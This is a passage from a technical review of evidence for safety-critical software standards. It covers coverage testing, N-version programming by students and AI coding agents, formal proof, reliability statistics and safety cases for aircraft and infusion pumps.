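| Measure the overall effect | Compare faults found after release in software built to different standards | Other differences between the industries could explain the result |
| Assess the parts | Run an experiment on each required technique | The techniques may work differently in combination |
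| Test a necessary condition | Ask assessors whether they interpret an objective in the same way | Can reveal a problem, but can't show that the standard works |
| Look at past problems | See whether a new rule reduces missed deadlines | New kinds of failure may appear |

Graydon and Holloway recommend combining several kinds of evidence, much as developers combine several kinds of test. This is difficult because companies keep their fault records confidential and few professional engineers have time to take part in experiments. They suggest that a trusted broker could anonymise the records and that employers could lend engineers to researchers. They also want standards committees to define what it would mean for their standard to work, so that researchers can test whether it does.

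Daniels proposes an experiment that would need no confidential records. One team would verify existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D. A second team would verify the same software to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and finally Level A. Researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent.

This would be a good test of how much the higher levels add to verification, though not of DO-178B's effect on how people write software. The researchers would also need to estimate how many defects each team missed. They could do this by using an old version of the software and checking the results against faults that users have reported since, provided the teams didn't already know about those faults.

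### Service history as evidence for one program

Some companies want to use service history to get ready-made software approved for aircraft. RTCA and EUROCAE asked a joint committee, SC-240/WG-117, to write guidance on this. The FAA's latest title for the planned supplement, DO-395, no longer includes service history, so the committee may have narrowed its plans.

Daniels and Tudor oppose relying on service history, arguing that past use is relevant only if the software, the hardware and the conditions of use stay the same and operators reliably record faults. After a software change, the hours start again from zero unless the company can justify keeping the earlier ones. Adding up hours across a fleet can also mislead, because running a million copies for one hour each doesn't show that any of them would run for a second hour without failing. The A330 and A340 filter had flown for many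 millions of hours before two badly timed spikes exposed its fault.

Yet Daniels and Tudor rely on service history when they argue that nearly 30 years of experience show DO-178B and DO-178C to be sufficient. Aircraft, software and suppliers changed during those years, so Daniels and Tudor's objections to service history apply to their own argument. The aviation record covers many different programs, so it is arguably better evidence about a way of working than about any one product. But that way of working includes the pilots, manufacturers and regulators that Rushby describes, and their contribution can't be separated from that of DO-178C using this record.

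## Experiments on the methods the standards rely on

Unlike service records, experiments can isolate the effect of a single method. Researchers have run them on MC/DC, on writing several independent versions of a program, and on formal proof. DO-178C requires MC/DC at Level A and allows proof to replace some reviews and tests. Regulators disagree about whether the most critical systems also need independently written versions.

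### MC/DC on a satellite

Companies rarely publish the results of their DO-178B testing, so Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested software from the scientific satellite HETE-2 instead. The program, about 6,000 lines of C, keeps the satellite pointing in the right direction. They first tested it against its specification in a simulator, then found which parts of the code fell short of MC/DC and wrote extra tests for those parts.

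Much of the untested code handled errors, such as failed sensors and impossible clock readings. Most of it worked, but one extra test showed that a wrong magnetometer value would crash the program.

Another fault involved the satellite's four solar panels. An early version of the program recorded their state as 0 (stowed) or 1 (deployed). The developers later gave each panel its own bit, so the value for four deployed panels became 15, but parts of the code still checked for 1. After the panels opened, the program therefore used the wrong mass distribution for the satellite. The effect was too small to notice in the simulator, but the coverage measurement revealed a condition that never came true.

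Dupuy and Leveson concluded that a weaker criterion would not have been enough, but their evidence is weak. They describe one problem that only MC/DC exposed, and it would have done no damage. Decision coverage would also have exposed the solar panel fault, though they attribute this to luck, because the decision joined its conditions with "or" rather than "and". Only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition. For the rest, MC/DC and decision coverage are the same, so MC/DC had little chance to do better.

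Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the testing time. Nobody in the study spent the same time on more tests against the specification, so the results can't show whether MC/DC was the best use of that time.

### Tests generated to reach coverage

Tools can now automatically generate tests that achieve MC/DC. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues examined how many faults such tests find. They used four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of an infusion pump. They made 250 faulty copies of each system, each with one small change such as a wrong operator, and removed those they could show behaved correctly. For comparison, they ran random tests with the same total number of steps as the MC/DC tests.

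These are the median shares of faulty copies that each kind of test detected when the researchers checked only the system's outputs:

| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display, first part | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, second part | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
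| Infusion pump, drug delivery | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Random tests did better than the generated tests on all four avionics systems. They did badly on the other three systems, where large parts of the program run only after a particular sequence of inputs. Even on those three, the generated tests missed more than half the faults.

The anti-ice valve shows how a test can achieve coverage and still miss a fault. Suppose the program has a second line after the one that calculates `valve_open`:

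`command := valve_open and power_on;`

To cover the ice signal, the tool needs two tests in which that signal changes `valve_open`. The tool may leave `power_on` at its default value, false, in both tests. The command is then false both times, so a tester who checks only the command won't notice if the program calculates `valve_open` incorrectly. Other tests must set `power_on` to true, but MC/DC doesn't require these two to do so.

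Gay and colleagues found that the generated tests tended to change only a few inputs and stop after one or two steps, often before a wrong value could reach an output. The random tests varied every input and ran for up to ten steps. When the researchers checked the program's internal values as well as its outputs, most of the gap between the two kinds of tests disappeared on the avionics systems.

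The researchers also tried a stricter criterion, observable MC/DC, which requires each condition's effect to reach something the tester checks. When they checked only outputs, tests generated to meet it beat random tests on all seven systems. But these tests are harder to generate and did much worse than random tests on the real faults in the pump's alarm software.

Those real faults came from earlier versions of the two pump programs. One fault allowed an infusion to start with an empty drug reservoir. For the drug delivery program, only 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. A failed test alerts developers to a fault, so MC/DC did poorly here. For the alarm program, about 94% of the tests of each kind failed, and one easily triggered fault caused most of the random test failures. Many of the real faults were omissions, and a tool that generates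 tests from the code can't generate them for missing code.

DO-178C partly avoids this problem because testers must write tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. The experiment gives some support for this order. When Gay and colleagues started with random tests and selected enough to achieve MC/DC, the selected tests usually found slightly more faults in the avionics systems than other random tests of the same length. The largest gain was about five percentage points. The support is indirect because these tests were random, not written from requirements.

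DO-178C also relies on testers to be honest about writing tests from the requirements before they measure code coverage. Gay and colleagues think it inevitable that some testers will generate tests from the code to save money. Those testers could link the tests to requirements later, and an assessor who saw only the finished records might not notice. IEC 62304 gives manufacturers more freedom to do this, because they choose their own acceptance criteria for software units. A manufacturer could set a coverage percentage as the criterion and use a tool to generate tests that reach it.

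Hemmati, Arefin and Loewen (2018) proposed applying MC/DC to the conditions in the specification. Tests would then cover the valve's airborne signal even if the programmer had forgotten to include it in the code.

### Do independent programmers make different mistakes?

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. Airbus used a simpler arrangement for the A310's slats and flaps. That system ran two versions and disconnected if they disagreed for too long.

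Majority voting among three versions of a program would reduce failures if the versions failed independently. If each version fails with a small probability *p*, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3*p*². For versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs, that is about three runs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether radar readings showed a threat that called for launching an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate program they trusted.

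Most of the programs were very reliable, and 23 of them gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 tests if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Some parts of the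 problem may have been hard for everyone.

They acknowledged the limits of their result. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and solved only one problem. Most of the students had little professional experience. The experiment showed that a calculation assuming the programs failed independently would be too optimistic, but it did not show that voting was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. Using the original specification, 23 models wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

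| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |
| Average reduction in failures from a vote of three | 19 times | 3 times |

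Programs written by different AI models and in different programming languages also shared mistakes. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake probably accounts for most of the shared failures. If two programs in a group of three make it, they outvote the correct one.

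### Is voting still worthwhile?

In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) argued that voting was worthwhile even though the failures were not independent. Using Knight and Leveson's data, Hatton estimated that three voted versions would be five to nine times as reliable as one version of the best current quality. The figure of 19 in the table compares the vote with the average student program, which is easier to beat.

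Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as the individual programs improved. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini disputed this in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000). When they removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's data one at a time, the advantage tended to grow, though unevenly. But in another experiment, with 20 programs running in six simulated conditions, it shrank. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 64 in one condition where the programs were fairly unreliable, but by a factor of only 2 in the condition where they were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their objection still matters because aircraft software is supposed to be very reliable before anyone considers adding a second version.

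European regulators have been more interested in dissimilar software than American regulators have. Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022 that EASA and the FAA disagreed and were trying to settle on a common approach. At a meeting that one of the two writers attended, EASA said it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against a shared error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. EASA says it requires independence, not dissimilar software as such.

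Daniels and Tudor found that EASA's position had weak foundations. It appeared in a 2014 draft that EASA never formally issued and that relied on a paper certification authorities have since withdrawn. That paper cited Littlewood and colleagues' reply to Hatton, which gives little support for dissimilar software. But the experiments do support EASA's basic concern that capable programmers can all miss the same fault, and that careful work by one team doesn't rule this out. A second version gives some extra protection, but the product of the two versions' failure rates shouldn't be treated as a measurement of how often both fail together.

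AI has made additional versions much cheaper to write, but a manufacturer would still have to verify each one, and verification accounts for much of the cost of certified software.

### Formal proof

Daniels and Tudor would rather use formal methods to improve a single version. They report a 2018 trial in which Warwick University's manufacturing group seeded 48 errors into the requirements and designs of six real automotive functions. One person reviewed them by hand, another used Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial tool, and a third used Modelworks, a formal tool made by D-RisQ.

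Daniels and Tudor report that all three methods found all 48 errors, and that Modelworks found one more that nobody had planted. Modelworks was 60% to 80% faster, and in one case cut the work from 52 hours to 10. Three people at a second company repeated the test on one function and got similar times.

Tudor works for D-RisQ, although a separate company, York Metrics, developed the measurement process. Only one person used each method, so some of the difference in speed could reflect skill. The project ran out of time before finishing the analysis of one function, which is hard to reconcile with every method finding every error. Even if they all did, the trial can't show which method is better at finding errors, so it is evidence only about cost.

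The main obstacle to proof has been the amount of work it takes. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Daniels and Tudor argue that faster processors have made automated proof increasingly practical, and they point to a widely used Microsoft tool that checks Windows device drivers. AI systems can now write both programs and proofs, which could reduce the work further.

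A computer can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. If proofs become easy enough to produce routinely, an aircraft or device manufacturer could rule out whole classes of fault instead of testing a sample of cases. It could also repeat the proof after every change, which matters because many recalls have followed changes to working software.

But a proof covers only the property it states. A program can be free of memory errors and still open the wrong valve. To prove that it opens the right one, somebody has to translate the requirement into a mathematical statement. An AI that confuses two kinds of circle when it writes a program could make the same mistake in that statement, and the proof would then confirm the wrong behaviour. So a person still needs to read the statement, though not necessarily the proof.

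If proofs were easy to produce, they could help with requirements by answering specific questions, such as whether Airbus's assumption about the A330's filter held, but engineers would still have to think of those questions themselves.

### What the researchers treated as correct

Each of these experiments needed a reference for correct behavior. Knight and Leveson used a trusted program, Ron and colleagues wrote a reference version in Python, and Gay and colleagues mostly compared their faulty copies with the originals. If the reference behavior had itself been dangerous, a program that reproduced it would have passed.

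Three independent teams working from Boeing's requirements for MCAS would probably have written programs that all pushed the nose down after a false sensor reading, so voting on their outputs would not have caught the error.

Dupuy and Leveson came closest to testing the specification as well. By measuring coverage, they found checks in the code on the satellite's clock and voltage readings that the specification did not mention. But they could find these omissions only because a programmer had thought to write the checks.

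## How much reliability testing can demonstrate

Knight and Leveson could measure how often their students' programs failed because they ran each one a million times and most failed at least once. Flight control software has to be so reliable that testers should expect to see no failures. They can then report only the number of failure-free hours, which is limited evidence of reliability.

### Three billion hours

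Suppose a program runs for *t* hours without failing, and its failure rate is a constant λ per hour. The probability of such a run is:

P(no failures in *t* hours) = e^(−λ*t*)

The higher the failure rate, the luckier the testers must have been. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would give the run less than a 5% chance of happening. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, they rule out every rate for which λ*t* is more than 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore:

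λ = 3/*t*

To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, *t* has to be 3 billion hours. That would take one computer about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years.

The same formula works for software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, with demands counted instead of hours. About 3,000 demands without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands.

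The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The test conditions must match real use, the software must stay the same, and the testers must notice every failure. If they see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*t*.

### Looking for a shortcut

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined several ways around this limit. Their target was a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure with a single computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers.

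A reliability growth model might shorten testing by extrapolating from how much a program improves as its developers fix faults. Butler and Finelli fitted a model to data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once its developers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the quickest of the six programs, finding the last fault that had to be removed to meet the target would take 45,000 years.

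Running several independently written versions of the software doesn't avoid the problem, because testers would still have to show that the versions almost never fail together, which takes just as long.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for software that rarely receives input. If a program receives one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, they could reach the same target in 16 days. Flight control software typically receives ten or more inputs a second, so it can't benefit from this. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers working on such software are in a "terrible bind", because they must either accept a much weaker requirement or give up measuring whether the software meets it.

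*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief to be updated with evidence. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, they would therefore need to see it run for a billion hours in testing without a failure.

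An assessor who already has a favourable opinion of a program can justify a shorter test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one example, an assessor tests a program for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. To conclude this, the assessor must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began.

A good track record can't easily justify such an opinion. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 11/12, or about 92%.

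### Why regulators turned to process evidence

Aviation regulators had accepted this problem before the two 1993 papers appeared. In 1985, DO-178A set no numerical limit on software errors because its committee had found no way to estimate them with enough confidence. DO-178C gives much the same reason. The 1993 papers strengthened this position by showing that better statistical models were unlikely to help because there was too little evidence. To approve such software, regulators had to judge it partly by how developers had built and checked it.

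Littlewood and Strigini did not think this solved the problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that people were citing their argument to defend DO-178B. Good practice doesn't demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ either. They preferred designing systems that depend less on their software, or openly setting a weaker requirement, at least for a system's first years in service. The second option would make approval a political decision about acceptable risk, which seems more honest than approving software against a rate that nobody can check.

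### The dispute over constant failure probability

Daniels and Tudor agree that testing can't demonstrate 10⁻⁹, but in 2022 they went further and called the usual model of software failure "fundamentally flawed". The model is a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each have the same probability of success, whatever happened before. They gave several examples of software that doesn't behave this way:

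- **Stored state:** A program adds 1 to a counter each time it runs, and fails when the counter passes 65,535. After 65,535 successes, the formula would put the chance of failure below 1 in 20,000, but the next run is certain to fail.
- **Leap days:** A program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing and then fails on the first leap day.
- **Changed environments:** Software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket failed catastrophically on the Ariane 5.

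Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, answered that some of these examples show people misusing the model. They called it a "textbook mistake" to predict how a program will behave on all dates without testing it on a proper sample of dates. They accepted that the Bernoulli model doesn't suit every program, but pointed out that more general models exist.

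Ladkin's *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) made the reply more precise. A trial needs a defined starting state, an input and an outcome. If testers reset the memory before each trial, the counter can't carry over to the next. The leap-day example is measured in hours, so it needs a different model, the Poisson process. No model justifies confidence about inputs that nobody has tried. Ladkin agreed, however, that engineers can't simply look up the required number of hours in a table, as some try to do with the table in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems.

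These replies are right about the examples, but difficulties remain in practice. Resetting the memory suits a shutdown system that acts once and stops. A flight control program or infusion pump runs for hours and carries values forward, so testers may have to treat a whole flight or infusion as one trial, which would make testing much slower.

Testers also have to know what the inputs are. Ladkin himself tells of a ship whose radar stopped working when experimenters jammed GPS signals. The manufacturer said the radar didn't use GPS, but one small component relied on it for timing. Ladkin answers that developers of safety-critical systems must know every input. The statistical result therefore depends on careful analysis of the software, which is process evidence.

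Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give Daniels and Tudor some further support. They considered an assessor with a 5% suspicion that successes tend to follow successes, perhaps because the tests are too easy, and calculated the lowest confidence in the software consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes starts to look like a sign that something is wrong with the tests. This is a worst case, and the paper's preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor already has some reason to think the software has no faults.

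### Modest targets and 30 years of service

Daniels and Tudor's broader case against statistical testing is weaker, because many systems don't need a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The software in the main protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. A separate hard-wired system, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, provided a second layer of protection. The constant-probability model is reasonable here because a year might pass between demands, so one demand is unlikely to affect the next. Daniels and Tudor concede that the model may suit a simple interlock with no stored state.

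Littlewood and Strigini also objected to the claim that nearly 30 years of service show DO-178B and DO-178C to be sufficient. They wrote that this is a statistical argument made without statistics. To complete it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of the approved systems had achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the guidance was the reason. They could then estimate the probability that the next system would achieve it too. Littlewood and Strigini expected that even this estimate would leave too high a risk of catastrophic failure over an aircraft type's lifetime, unless testing and service experience reduced it. The exchange refutes Daniels and Tudor's claim to have a non-statistical alternative, but not their point about hidden inputs and stored state.

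Rejecting evidence from use can also add risk. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors had run for decades without a software failure. Because the company designed them before IEC 61508 existed, the standard would nominally require it to rewrite the software before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. The new code might contain faults that the old code didn't. Keeping the old software seems more sensible, provided the new application uses the sensors in the same way.

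### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed a way to combine process evidence with failure-free operation. It builds on the idea of possible perfection, which Littlewood had introduced in 1998. Suppose the development work justifies a probability *p* that the software has no dangerous faults. If it does have one, let *q* be the chance of failure on each flight. Then:

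P(no failure in *n* flights) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first doesn't depend on *n*. If *p* is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing dangerously, however many flights the fleet makes.

Failure-free flights provide evidence about *q*. A large *q* would probably have caused a failure during testing, and a tiny one would rarely matter, so the worst values lie in between. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) presents a method that uses the worst possible value, so the assessor doesn't have to guess *q*.

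Suppose *p* is 90%, flights are alike and independent, and test aircraft have made 1,000 flights without a software failure. The method then gives these results:

| Further flights | Lowest probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.7% |
| 100 million | 90.0% |

For 10,000 flights, the worst *q* is about one failure in 4,000. Software that fails this rarely can pass the tests and still fail soon afterwards. The tests add useful confidence about early service but almost none about the lifetime of a large fleet.

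Rushby and colleagues argue that this is enough at first, because only a few aircraft fly in the first six months. If those flights go well, they support confidence in the flights of the next six months, when the fleet is larger. In the example, 10,000 more flights without a failure would raise the figure for the following 10,000 from 92.7% to 97.5%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that extends this "bootstrapping" to self-driving vehicles and to software that has changed since its earlier use.

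This is a plausible account of how aircraft certification manages without billions of hours of testing, but it relies heavily on *p*. A value of 90% would be far too low in practice, because an aircraft with ten such systems would have only about a 35% chance that all ten were free of dangerous faults, if their faults were independent. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, a value of 99% would require 98 successful projects in a row. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many out of 100 systems that met a group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail because of a relevant mistake. The resulting number would measure the certifiers' opinions.

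The probability also has to cover mistakes in the requirements, such as the ones behind MCAS.

A single failure proves that the software has a fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that the guaranteed probability of further failure-free operation then drops to zero, unless the assessor can justify more detailed beliefs about how bad a fault might be. With bootstrapping, the failure that reveals an overconfident estimate may happen with passengers on board.

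### A probability of one or no probability at all

Because no failure rate is available for software, IEC 62304 assumes a failure probability of 1 when classifying it. DO-178C gives no rate for any software level, so aircraft engineers leave software errors out of the calculated probability of a catastrophic failure. This has the same effect on the calculation as assuming that there are no errors.

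The medical rule is more cautious, but it treats the best and worst programs alike, so it can't help manufacturers decide whether a Class C program without outside protection is safe enough. DO-178C avoids an invented number, but this makes the calculated 10⁻⁹ look more complete than it is.

For some systems, testing could support a numerical reliability claim, although neither standard requires it. Suppose an infusion pump has a software limiter that acts only when the motor runs too fast, and the manufacturer claims that it fails once in 100,000 demands. About 300,000 simulated demands without a failure would support that claim. At ten seconds each, they would take five weeks on one limiter. The simulated demands would have to resemble real ones, and the test equipment would have to recognise a wrong response, which Littlewood and Strigini see as a growing source of doubt now that computers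 have made long tests cheap.

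## Safety cases as a remedy

A safety case for an infusion pump is a written explanation of how the test results, the circuit design and the effects of the drug together make a fatal overdose unlikely. Three hundred thousand simulated demands without a failure would be good evidence that the pump's limiter works, but they would not show that the pump is safe. Supporters think that writing the explanation down exposes mistakes that a list of required records can hide, while critics think it mostly helps people persuade themselves that the system is safe.

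### What an argument contains

The main statement in a safety case is its claim, such as "this pump is acceptably safe for giving morphine in hospital". Evidence consists of known facts, including test results and analyses. Context defines the terms and limits the claim to certain conditions. An assumption is a statement that the argument depends on but offers no support for. The reasoning, which Holloway and Graydon call a warrant, explains why the evidence is enough to justify the claim.

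A claim can also rest on narrower claims, each with its own evidence, so a large case has many layers. Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses a different shape for each part. The reasoning distinguishes a safety case from a folder of test reports. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls the explicit argument the main novelty of the approach, since standards already specify evidence.

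### A small case for the pump limiter

Suppose the manufacturer of the morphine pump writes this case for its limiter, the separate circuit that cuts power when the motor runs too fast:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | A fatal overdose caused by the motor running too fast is acceptably unlikely | The three claims below |
| Context | One pump model, adult hospital patients, one strength of morphine | |
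| Reasoning | Such an overdose can happen only if the motor runs too fast and the limiter fails to stop it | |
| Claim 1 | Below the limiter's cut-off speed, the motor cannot deliver a fatal dose | Flow measurements and dose calculations |
| Claim 2 | The limiter fails at most once in 100,000 demands | 300,000 simulated demands without a failure |
| Claim 3 | Whatever makes the motor run too fast does not also disable the limiter | Drawings that show a separate circuit board and power supply |
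| Assumption | The nurse has loaded morphine of the stated strength | |

A reviewer now objects that the limiter and the control program read the same speed sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the program speeds the motor up to compensate, and the limiter does not detect the excess speed.

This objection is a defeater, which *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021) defines as a statement that may cause the audience not to believe the conclusion. The evidence in the table is still accurate. The limiter passed its tests because the test equipment supplied a correct speed signal, and the limiter does have its own board and power supply. But claim 3 is false, and the main claim depends on it. If a stuck sensor causes even one in 1,000 of the occasions when the motor runs too fast, the limiter will fail about 100 times as often as claim 2 allows.

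To fix this, the manufacturer has to give the limiter its own sensor and repeat the tests with the main sensor stuck. Rewording the safety case isn't enough.

Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer could have recorded the limiter as a risk control measure and cited the same tests as proof that it works. The safety case made the problem easier to find because claim 3 stated what had to be true, which gave the reviewer a specific claim to challenge. But a less careful author could have left claim 3 out.

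### The argument DO-178C leaves unstated

In the Explicate '78 project, Holloway and Graydon worked out the safety case that DO-178C implies. They used the document's wording where possible, speculated as little as they could about the reasons behind it, and finished writing the argument before they judged it.

At Level D, the main claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two claims support it:

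1. The high-level requirements properly develop the system requirements.
2. The object code satisfies the high-level requirements.

The main claim is about safety, but both supporting claims are about correctness. They support it only if a separate safety process supplies requirements that eventually cover everything needed for safety, including any derived requirements that the software team adds. Holloway and Graydon think this is reasonable in aviation, where such a process exists. They also think DO-178C's dependence on that process is so well hidden that some of its critics seem unaware of it.

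The argument also depends on the quality of the applicant's records, which are the evidence at the bottom of every branch. DO-178C states that these records should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. Its objectives require checks of only some of these qualities, and only in some records, so Holloway and Graydon had to treat the records' quality as an assumption. They suggest that some assessors demand proof of it and others don't, which might partly explain why companies report such different amounts of work to gain approval.

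The reasons behind the objectives were the hardest part to recover. At Level D, for example, an applicant must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to them. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in DO-178C or its companion document, DO-248C, of why this is enough, so they simply asserted that it is in the reasoning they wrote for this step. Members of the DO-178C committee had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why, and least about why an objective should begin at one software level and not another.

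DO-178C lets an applicant replace an objective with a newer method if the applicant can justify the alternative, but Rushby points out that this is difficult when the original method has no stated justification to match.

Rushby was more willing to interpret the text. He concluded that the main purpose of the section on reviewing high-level requirements is to show that nothing from the system requirements is missing or wrong and that nothing unnecessary has been added. He suggested that some of the section's five other objectives are there to increase confidence in these main checks. For instance, if the requirements are verifiable, reviewers are more likely to have compared them correctly. This interpretation is sensible, but nobody can confirm that the committee intended it.

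Holloway and Graydon found the overall argument generally adequate in the abstract. They could not judge its lower levels without a specific project, because whether three kinds of check are enough depends on what each project's records contain. In their view, this supports the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

### Three properties in place of 71 objectives

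Explicate '78 also suggested that regulators could approve software on the basis of an argument instead of a fixed list of objectives. The project contributed to the first draft of the "overarching properties", a short set of conditions meant to be sufficient for approving a system. A working group with members from industry and government developed them, and NASA published the definitions in 2019. The examples here use the anti-ice valve:

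| Property | What the applicant has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the system's behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people need from it | The description includes keeping the valve shut if the hot-air duct leaks |
| Correctness | The system does what the description specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions | The valve opens and closes when it should |
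| Innocuity | Anything in the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect | A leftover cold-weather branch in the code cannot open the valve dangerously |

Intent goes further than DO-178C, because the applicant has to show that the description is complete. But Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists two assumptions that limit how much this can achieve. It assumes that the people who state the needs know enough to do so, and that the safety assessment happens separately. If no safety engineer thinks of a leaking duct, an applicant could argue sincerely for all three properties and still miss the danger.

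The working group first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a system has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed weaknesses in that approach, so the group published the properties alone and later added a guide to writing arguments about them. An applicant therefore has to propose and justify both what it will show and how. Daw and Holloway accept that this is a big change for companies and regulators used to working through a list.

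Researchers have tried the properties on a system that keeps drones inside a permitted area, on automatic code generators and on the controller of an aircraft's auxiliary power unit. Daw and Holloway regard these studies as proof that the idea is practical. The studies show that engineers can write such arguments, but not that different regulators would judge an argument the same way.

The properties are not yet an established route to approval. In July 2026, almost ten years after the properties were first presented publicly, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reported that the FAA and NASA were still considering them as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. They are intended for software that existing standards can't handle, such as trained models.

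### What the FDA asked pump manufacturers for

Medicine has more practical experience with safety cases. After years of infusion pump recalls and injuries, the FDA asked manufacturers in 2010 draft guidance to submit a safety case with each new or modified pump. The final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), is still listed as current. It is a recommendation, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

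The main claim must cover the pump's intended users and conditions of use. The manufacturer then argues that it has dealt with the causes of four kinds of hazard: errors in delivering the drug, the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injuries such as burns or electric shock. The FDA lists possible causes in eight tables, from uninitialised software variables to children or pets interfering with the pump. It tells manufacturers to treat these as examples and do their own analysis, which should include foreseeable misuse and common-cause failures, where one fault disables several protections, as a fault in the shared speed sensor would.

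The FDA made some further recommendations from its experience of reviewing safety cases:

- Give a separate argument that the hazard analysis itself is complete.
- Justify the limits used to decide whether each protection is good enough.
- Show that every hazardous situation has at least one protection, and that each protection works in the final design.
- Keep the case up to date for as long as the pump is in use.

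Under both IEC 62304 and DO-178C, a manufacturer can control every hazard on its list and still hurt someone because the list omits a hazard. A separate argument that the list is complete can't guarantee that it is, but it does require the manufacturer to explain how it searched for hazards.

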